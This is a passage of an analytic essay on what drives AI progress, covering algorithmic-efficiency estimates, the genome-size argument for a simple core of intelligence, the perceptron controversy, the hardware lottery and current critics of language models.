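Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects many of them, including those from his own 2025 study. Some cover only pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, while others also include some post-training, such as practice at reasoning. The highest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

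| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated) |
| Ho's 2025 study | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16–60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Ho's 2026 guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

These differences compound. Over five years, progress at 3× a year cuts the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of 243, while progress at 60× a year cuts it by a factor of nearly 800 million.

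MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. The later model can learn from the earlier model's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving appears to come from better methods. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't explain how anyone gets beyond the best existing model.

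The samples are also small. MIRI drew a line through the models that were most efficient for their date, and such a line may depend on only a handful of models. In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, was similarly capable, and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would increase 5^12 times, or about 244 million times, in a year. Newer models may also score well because companies trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

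Statistical assumptions can also make estimates too high. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called that a potentially "devastating rebuttal".

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that all put progress at a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. Two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it, so the similar figures don't confirm one another. Ho's "several times a year" seems a reasonable summary, and any more exact figure depends heavily on the method.

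### How few ideas account for the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a severalfold yearly gain reflects a steady supply of new ideas. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed.

Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so some of them must overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces brings the total to about 76 times. The earlier study's estimate was 22,000 times, which is nearly 300 times as large.

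The missing gains seem to come from ideas whose value grows with scale. Suppose a new design needs half the compute of an old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At a million times the compute, the new design is 128 times as efficient as the old one, without any further new ideas.

When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, they found this pattern. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the trend to about 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, and divided the total gain into three parts:

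| Source of the gain | Gain at about 10^22 operations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other improvements studied | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to roughly 3,360 times, and the shares are based on logarithms so that they add up. The second row refers to a correction made in 2022, when DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised using most additional compute for larger models.

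This partly supports John Carmack's view that a handful of simple ideas produced the field's recent advances. It also means that measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. For example, a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at two times. So we can't use efficiency estimates to measure how quickly new ideas have arrived.

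The figure of 352 is much less certain than the pattern. The LSTM experiments used at most about 10^17 operations, so the figure depends on the trend holding for another five orders of magnitude. Ho's 2024 study put the transformer's advantage over older designs at only 6.6 times at about the same level of compute, with a range of 3 to 28. That study used a formula in which the transformer cuts the loss by a fixed proportion. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers for large-scale training but hardly any time tuning LSTMs for it, so the baseline may be weaker than it had to be, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the difference between the trends by 25 per cent.

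### Better data

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han (2026) experimented with data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored each combination on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from 2025.

With the largest computing budget tested, 10^19 operations, the newer training text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The text had improved mainly because people collected far more of it and filtered it better. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which text would most improve a model.

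Beren Millidge makes a similar case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* and objects to using "algorithmic progress" for everything that more compute doesn't explain. Ho finds this plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs, so it is hard to believe that design alone made the newer model a million times as efficient.

The result may not hold for large models. A small network has little capacity, so poor text wastes a larger share of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to be trained on it dozens of times. Patel and Han add that many design changes help by preventing big training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. Whether filtering counts as data or as an idea is also debatable. A program that learns which text is useful is a new training method,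 but we learn nothing from it about how a mind should be organised.

### Do ideas or experiments limit discovery?

Karpathy's experiment is some evidence that a lack of ideas held back progress. A 1989 workstation could have tested dropout in under two weeks, but nobody published the method until 2012. The shortage of computing power also made dropout harder to find, because at twelve days a run, one workstation could test only about 30 versions a year, compared with nearly 90,000 on Karpathy's laptop.

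For most of AI's history, computers were too slow to test the larger ideas. Gundlach and colleagues began fitting their trends at runs of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards. A 1-MIPS computer of the kind Moravec described would have needed more than 300 years for one such run. A researcher in 1975 could have written down something like a transformer but could not have tested it to learn that it worked well.

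Results from small experiments can also fail to hold at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This has happened with some optimizers and changes to the transformer. OpenAI's 2020 advice about model size was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small. Good ideas can also fail when tested on models that are too small. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, though it helps current models a great deal.

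Some discoveries don't need a larger training run. Capabilities improved during the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that much of the past improvement in data looks like the result of trying different text and measuring the results. Automated researchers could do a lot of that testing.

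The question matters for forecasts that AI will soon speed up AI research. Thousands of artificial researchers could make progress very fast if the main shortage is of ideas, but most of them would be waiting for computers if it is of large experiments. Economists describe the returns to research with a number that equals 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. Above 1, each advance can speed up the next. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Ho thinks they overstate the contribution of research, because some of the gains came from scaling up a few old ideas. He expects a shortage of compute to slow this feedback loop considerably, but not necessarily to prevent it.

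The evidence fits the view that progress came from both new ideas and more computing power and data. Researchers have to think of new designs, but they need large experiments to tell which of the many plausible ones are worth pursuing.

### What an outsider without compute can do

Better methods have helped people outside large companies much less than they have helped the companies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a run of 10^16 operations, about a decade of better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would predict over ten years. Only those who can afford very large runs get gains of thousands of times.

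An outsider could still have noticed the transformer, because even at the higher loss it was almost eight times as efficient as an LSTM. But a single small experiment could not have shown that the advantage would grow, which is a further reason to compare designs at several sizes and check whether the gap widens. A design that loses at the smallest size but steadily catches up may be more interesting than one that wins by a constant 20 per cent.

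One modern AI chip can do 10^19 operations in roughly a day, so a determined amateur could repeat some of Patel and Han's runs. Matching the amount of computing that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023 would take about 1,300 times as long, or three and a half years on the same chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that the largest models of early 2024 used hundreds of times more than that. Carmack's few tens of thousands of lines of code might fit on a laptop, but testing whether they were the right ones could require a data centre.

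## Does the human brain show that the missing idea is simple?

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and, without a data centre, learns everything people can do. It is the obvious evidence for anyone who thinks a short program for general intelligence exists. Hans Moravec argued from how readily evolution produced intelligence, but the record of life on Earth isn't enough to settle how readily that happened. A better argument is that specifying a brain takes little information.

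### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, gives the best statement of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which begins with random connections and becomes good at seeing, speaking or planning through experience.

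He adds that even people who doubt this should accept that the design of the entire brain fits into the genome, a person's full set of DNA. The genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and the rest of the body. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

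The last point matters most. If the brain had a separate mechanism for every ability, the one for rocket science would have had to evolve before anybody needed it. Evolution doesn't select for future needs, so people must have worked out rocket science with something more general. Byrnes calls this a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models lack it.

He also expects that once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence (AI far better than people in essentially every field) will take at most about 30 person-years of further work. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system as capable as a person. Neither claim follows from the core being simple, since a simple method can still need a lot of computing power or years of refinement.

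### What fits in a genome

Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome holds. The genome therefore can't contain a list of the connections. It has to specify rules for growing a brain, and most of the brain's detail has to come from those rules and from experience.

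The genome's size does limit how complex the brain's design can be, but less tightly than it sounds. John Carmack contrasted his imagined AGI, which he estimated at a few tens of thousands of lines of code, with the Chrome browser. At 40 characters a line, Chrome comes to about a gigabyte, and the genome has room for a design nearly as long. Nobody knows how much of the genome specifies how the brain learns, but even 1 per cent would have room for about 190,000 lines, several times Carmack's estimate.

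Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit on how much is new in humans. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Recording the position and new letter of each change takes about 34 bits, so recording them all takes about 75 megabytes. This leaves out longer insertions and duplications, but most of the single-letter changes probably do nothing. The additions that made an ape's brain human may therefore be quite small, but AI researchers would first need the equivalent of an ape's brain to add them to.

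### Why a short recipe can be hard to find

All these figures limit the length of the design, but not the work of finding it. There are about 10^301 different strings of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text. If a trillion computers had each tested a trillion strings a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 4 × 10^41 of them.

Nobody searches for ideas that blindly, so the example exaggerates the difficulty. How much depends on whether a partly correct recipe partly works. Suppose the 1,000 bits consist of 100 pieces of 10 bits each. If a researcher can tell when any one piece is right, finding them all takes at most 102,400 tests. If nothing works until every piece is right, the search can still take about 10^301 tests.

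One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that the brain's method must be built from many innovations that were each useful on their own, because evolution keeps a change only if the animal does at least about as well with it. This gives some reason for optimism, since researchers might be able to find the innovations one at a time. But it also counts against there being a single missing idea. The reader added that the genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations, and that the six layers of the cortex seem complex enough for at least six.

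Another reader doubted that people could follow evolution's path. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing to move until the last piece is in place. The steps that led to the brain were also useful along the way, but they helped fish and early mammals with tasks that an AI researcher would probably never think to test.

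A third commenter pointed out that short ideas can still take years to find, as with language models, whose core he thought would fit in a 30-page guide. Byrnes doesn't dispute this. He compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, which might turn out to be elegant despite taking generations to find. He also cites the decades of confusion about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. So although Byrnes is the strongest advocate of a simple core, he doesn't share the outsider's conclusion that somebody should have found it by now.

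### Disputes about the biology

Evolution selected among an enormous number of brains. There are perhaps 10^19 insects alive at any time. At one generation a year for 400 million years, that makes around 4 × 10^27 small brains. Most were nowhere near our own line of descent, so the figure overstates the search that produced ours. By comparison, Jozefowicz and colleagues searched through ten thousand recurrent networks, which was unusually thorough for AI research. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of evolution's search engineers can skip.

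The genome also doesn't build a brain by itself. An egg cell supplies the machinery that reads the DNA, chemistry folds the proteins, and growing cells attract, repel and signal one another. A very short computer program can do a great deal if it calls on a large library of existing code, and physics and chemistry serve as that library for a growing brain. An equivalent program might have to include some of what physics and chemistry provide, so 775 megabytes is not a strict upper limit on its length.

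This objection is right in principle, but it probably matters less than it seems, because a programmer can also skip much of what evolution had to do. To get from a rat's brain to a human one, evolution had to prevent cancers in the extra tissue and grow more blood vessels to supply it with oxygen. A researcher who wants a larger network changes one number and pays for more computers.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether all of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that it does, and some experiments support him. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets behaved as though they could see with the rewired area. In people born blind, the visual cortex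 becomes active when they read Braille.

But the cortex also varies from place to place. The part that controls movement has hardly any of the fourth layer, which is thick in the areas that receive sensory input. In monkeys and people, the main visual area has far more neurons under each patch of surface than other areas do. The ferrets' rewired maps were also less orderly than normal visual ones. These differences might reflect different settings of one algorithm or different algorithms, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the algorithm is.

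Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that the cortex also depends on older structures underneath it. A reader who had worked on models of one of these structures, the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. The main difference between people and language models would then be in the older structures. If this reader is right, the uniform cortex is evidence for a simple idea that the field already has. This view would also fit the fact that several newer architectures match transformers without clearly beating them, although another reader replied that they might all share the same limitation.

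In the argument from farming and rockets, the brain gets credit for things that culture did. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so people with the same brain design went without farming for 96 per cent of that time. One of Byrnes's readers added that farming grew out of things hunter-gatherers already did, such as burning land to attract game and encouraging useful plants. No single brain invented rockets, because the people who developed them inherited thousands of years of recorded knowledge and added a little. The brain's learning method is still impressive, but it produced nothing remarkable until it had a civilisation around it, so it may not be the whole explanation.

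If the cortex runs one simple algorithm, it's odd that nobody has worked out what it is. Byrnes says there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. In 1986, researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces everything that worm does. Byrnes expects that once somebody understands the brain in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will quickly supply the details. That could happen, but nobody has that outline yet, so his prediction is untested.

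### A few insights or thousands

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Much of the disagreement was about whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or many small ones. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team foresaw the future of computing better than almost anyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke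 up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. His list of things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest included "lumpy design", in which quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. He evidently thought most useful technology isn't lumpy.

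Yudkowsky was more interested in feedback, especially how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself and how much each success helps with the next. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. According to a criticism that Byrnes cites, Yudkowsky also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Byrnes still finds that plausible.

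Engelbart is a weaker example than Hanson needed. A computer mouse can't learn, so Engelbart's team had to find every small insight itself. A brain learns most of its insights, so a designer who understood how brains learn might need only a few and could let the machine learn the thousands of others. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the small insights are part of the learning method or part of what it learns.

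Language models have since supported part of each man's view. Hanson defended the Cyc project in the same debate, agreeing with Douglas Lenat that a mind mostly needs to know a lot. He was right that knowledge matters, since GPT-3 contains a vast amount of it in 175 billion parameters. But nobody typed that knowledge in, and the code used to learn it is only thousands of lines long, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have expected. Hanson has so far been more accurate about who would build such systems, which came from large companies that borrowed freely from one another's published work.

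### "Someone would have found it"

A common reply to Byrnes is that if a much more powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it. He associates this argument with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and agrees with part of it. He says that technologies with the potential to be extremely profitable have rarely made a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier.

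He does offer some exceptions, such as the wheeled suitcase, which didn't become an ordinary product until the 1970s, and baseball's "torpedo" bat of 2025, which puts more of the wood where the batter tends to hit the ball. These show that people can overlook simple ideas, but hardly anyone was looking for these ones, whereas thousands of able people have tried to build general AI, knowing that success could make them rich.

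Bitcoin is a better example. Since at least the 1990s, researchers had wanted digital money that needed no bank, and most of the components existed by the end of that decade, about ten years before someone combined them. Byrnes's last example, the nuclear chain reaction, is different because physicists lacked knowledge they needed. They discovered fission in 1938 and had a working reactor four years later, so they overlooked very little. Byrnes suggests in a footnote that progress in AI may also depend on some missing piece of understanding. That is possible, but if so, a clever outsider could not simply have noticed the idea.

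Seventy years of failure is strong evidence against an idea that is easy to find, but only weak evidence against one that is hard to find. If the field had a 10 per cent chance of finding the idea each year, the chance of seventy years without success would be less than one in a thousand. With a 2 per cent chance each year, it would be 24 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if, as seems likely, researchers had too little computing power for a fair test in most of those years.

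One commenter put a stronger version of the objection to Byrnes, arguing that even if the complete new method exists, people would have warning of it because somebody would have a worse one first. The worse method might need a thousand times more computing power than a brain does, but developers would run it on the largest available machines first and probably combine it with language models to get some use out of it early. The commenter therefore expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a large cluster would have a cruder system that was already automating much of AI research.

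Byrnes replied that a crude version would attract little notice, because language models already do so much that a new approach has to be nearly finished before it can do anything they can't. He compared such an approach with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The commenter answered that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to progress through the range of human skill. He estimated that getting from a skilled Go player's level to well beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

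The commenter seems to have the better argument. Most of the ideas that survived testing, such as attention and residual connections, were useful in their first, crude forms, and people noticed them quickly. But those ideas all improved kinds of systems that already worked. There are few examples of a new method that didn't build on the existing one at all, so nobody can say with much confidence how one would emerge.

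### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Some critics think the brain is no guide to what engineers can do. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. But they claim to prove that learning from data about people cannot produce such a machine, because the problem is intractable. The computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

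Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She has perfect records of situations and of what people did in them, and she can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find an algorithm A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation whose description has length at most n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The term ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 5, random guessing is human-like 5 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm has to do only slightly better than that, and her method has to find such an algorithm only some of the time.

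Van Rooij and colleagues connect this task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must say whether a short, fast program can predict every answer or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia's method worked, she could run it on the examples and solve the problem by checking whether the resulting program did better than a coin toss. Since the problem is supposed to be intractable, her method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

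In the proof, she runs her method on the other problem's examples, which can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate and need not have anything to do with people. The proof therefore applies only to methods that can learn every such pattern, and not to a method that learns human behaviour but fails on everything else.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified this assumption and showed that it leads to false conclusions. The mathematics is not specific to people, so if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the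 midpoint.

Human behaviour and natural images both have a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method can exploit such structure if it has the right inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. Convolution gives a network one such bias for images. Guerzhoy thinks that to repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that no inductive bias makes it learnable.

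Van Rooij and colleagues say that a real engineer's task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because she has perfect data. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to handle patterns no human would ever produce, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and that good biases for learning general intelligence might exist without anyone ever finding them.

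A child learns to behave like a human from a limited amount of experience, so the problem is tractable for at least one kind of learner. But children start with a human brain, whose biases took evolution an extremely long time to produce. Finding similar biases could therefore still be hard, although the proof doesn't show that it's infeasible.

Others reject the first step of the outsider's argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. They also reject the principle of universality that David Deutsch relied on. Even if they are right that nobody can model a person accurately, AGI doesn't require such a model if it is defined by what a machine can do. A brain acts sensibly in an open-ended world without an accurate model of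 that world or of anyone else's brain.

### What brains establish

Human brains show that a physical system can learn the full range of things people do, starting from a design that fits in under a gigabyte of DNA and with the help of a body and a culture. They also give good reason to think that today's training methods are wasteful. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on more than 10 trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also see, touch and move, and they inherit biases that a new network lacks. But it's hard to believe that those advantages explain so large a gap without any difference in how children and models learn.

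None of this shows that the difference is one idea, or that a machine has to learn the way a brain does. Models that need 100,000 times as much text can already solve mathematics problems that very few people can. We also can't infer from the brain how long the search will take. Even Byrnes, who is unusually confident that a simple core exists, puts its discovery at "probably 5 to 25 years" away and says it could take longer.

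## Has the field overlooked better ideas?

Somebody may already have found the missing idea and had it overlooked by the field, although Steven Byrnes thinks nobody has found it yet. Researchers wrongly dismissed neural networks, which every leading AI system now relies on. Most of the field had given up on them by about 1970, and they did not become dominant until the 2010s.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

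In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold and no otherwise. Rosenblatt's group proved that a simple rule for adjusting the weights would always find weights that worked, if any existed.

For some tasks none exist. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has to say yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t:

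- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t can't be below 0.
- With one input at 1, the answer must be yes, so a and b must each be greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1, the total is a + b, which is more than 2t and therefore more than t. The perceptron says yes, but the right answer is no.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that add up the outputs of many detectors, each connected to a set of points in a picture. Such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to every point. It can tell whether a shape is all in one piece only if its detectors get larger as the picture grows. A machine that does either task on a small picture therefore can't be extended to a big one just by adding more detectors of the same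 size.

Adding another layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, a second detects that both are, and a third subtracts the second answer from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle. They guessed without proof that extending their analysis to more layers would be "sterile", and they were wrong.

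### How much the book mattered

According to The Open University, the American government cut nearly every kind of AI research it funded in the early 1970s, although people often credit Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* with ending the perceptron's generous funding. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks himself, thought the book's proofs came too late to matter. Minsky and Papert later blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning rule than Rosenblatt's.

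In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran described a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argued that once a scientific dispute closes, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its view look plausible. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he attributed the belief that the proofs in *Perceptrons* had finished neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and facts for a program to reason with. This seems about right. The theorems were correct but covered a restricted kind of network, and the case against deeper networks was the opinion of two leaders of the rival approach. The book probably hastened a decline that had several causes.

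A minority kept working on neural networks. Kunihiko Fukushima built a many-layered vision network in Japan around 1980. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from an error to adjust every layer. Others had found versions of it earlier. Interest grew, then faded in the 1990s, when simpler statistical methods did as well on the small datasets available. From 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a group led by Hinton that included Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in a competition to classify photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

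The neglect delayed progress less than these dates suggest. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, in The Gradient, points out that researchers had most of the basic ideas by the 1990s but lacked large datasets and powerful computers. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken about 15,000 years at the 1 MIPS typical of AI programs until 1990. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 could have done it in about three months, but the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from didn't appear until 2009. A commenter on the essay *the perceptron controversy* also thinks that special chips for neural networks would probably have been unaffordable twenty years earlier. If researchers had never lost faith in neural networks, they might have achieved similar results some years sooner, but hardly in the 1970s.

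### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this kind of bad luck a name. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications at once, and ordinary processors handled these badly because they lose time moving data to and from memory. The popular programming languages of the time, Lisp and Prolog, also favoured symbolic AI. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to be good at the multiplications neural networks need. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, while a system built a year later did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

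She thinks the lottery now favours neural networks in their current form. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so chip companies design for calculations they know customers will want. An AI method that needs different calculations may run so slowly on these chips that its inventor gives up.

Her main modern example is the capsule network, of which Hinton and two colleagues at Google published a working version in 2017. An ordinary vision network can recognise an eye, a nose and a mouth while paying too little attention to how they are arranged. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a list of numbers. The list's overall size gives the probability that something is present, and its direction describes that thing's position, size and tilt. Capsules then combine parts into wholes:

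1. Each lower capsule, such as one for a nose, predicts what each higher capsule, such as one for a face, should contain.
2. The network combines the predictions for each higher capsule.
3. It strengthens the connections whose predictions agree with the combined result and weakens the rest.
4. It repeats the process a few times.

In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that the capsules they worked on at Google ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the specialised chips that nearly all AI researchers use. The software for those chips relies on a small set of carefully tuned operations, and capsules need different ones. The easiest solution was to rearrange the data to fit the standard operations, which meant copying about 100 times more data than necessary.

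Tools that automatically write code for new operations gave mixed results. After a 17-minute search, one found a version of a capsule operation that beat hand-written code, but a network may need many operations. On a standard image operation, an hour's search produced code eight times slower than it should have been. Barham and Isard complained that engineers were improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

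But capsules also had faults that better chips would not have fixed. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested five methods of setting the strength of the connections between capsules. These methods often did worse than making all the connections equally strong or setting their strengths at random.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, built 121 versions of the network and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to make it work. In a version with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two destinations on average, almost regardless of the picture. The network still classified 99.2 per cent of distorted handwritten digits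 correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the inactive capsules to a vanishing gradient. By their account, the best capsule model had reached about 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet, compared with about 91 per cent for the best transformer-based system. These faults appeared in small networks, which even badly suited chips can train. Better hardware might have helped someone find a remedy, so unsuitable chips could still have held capsules back, but capsules are weak evidence that the field is missing a better idea. Hooker says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her most convincing example remains neural networks before graphics chips.

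### What today's critics think is missing

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. He argues that predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless because details such as moving leaves are unpredictable. His alternative, called JEPA, turns a scene into a compressed description and predicts only how that description will change. In 2022 he set out a complete design with separate modules for perception, prediction, memory, planning and judging outcomes, a set close to the outsider's list of parts.

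The prediction module has had the best results so far. In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that weren't in the training data used it to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, succeeding in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the same year other robots were attempting much longer household chores using models adapted from language-model technology. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

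Ilya Sutskever, who helped to start the scaling era at OpenAI, said in a podcast in November 2025 that it was ending. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He thinks models lack generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but will probably have a less successful career than someone who did well after 100 hours. He had ideas about the cause but declined to discuss them, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, had not yet released a model for outsiders to test.

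Rich Sutton argues that a language model learns what people would say, not what happens when it acts. He also argues that it stops learning once training ends. He wants systems that keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* is popular with people who favour scaling, but he doesn't think language models are the right thing to scale.

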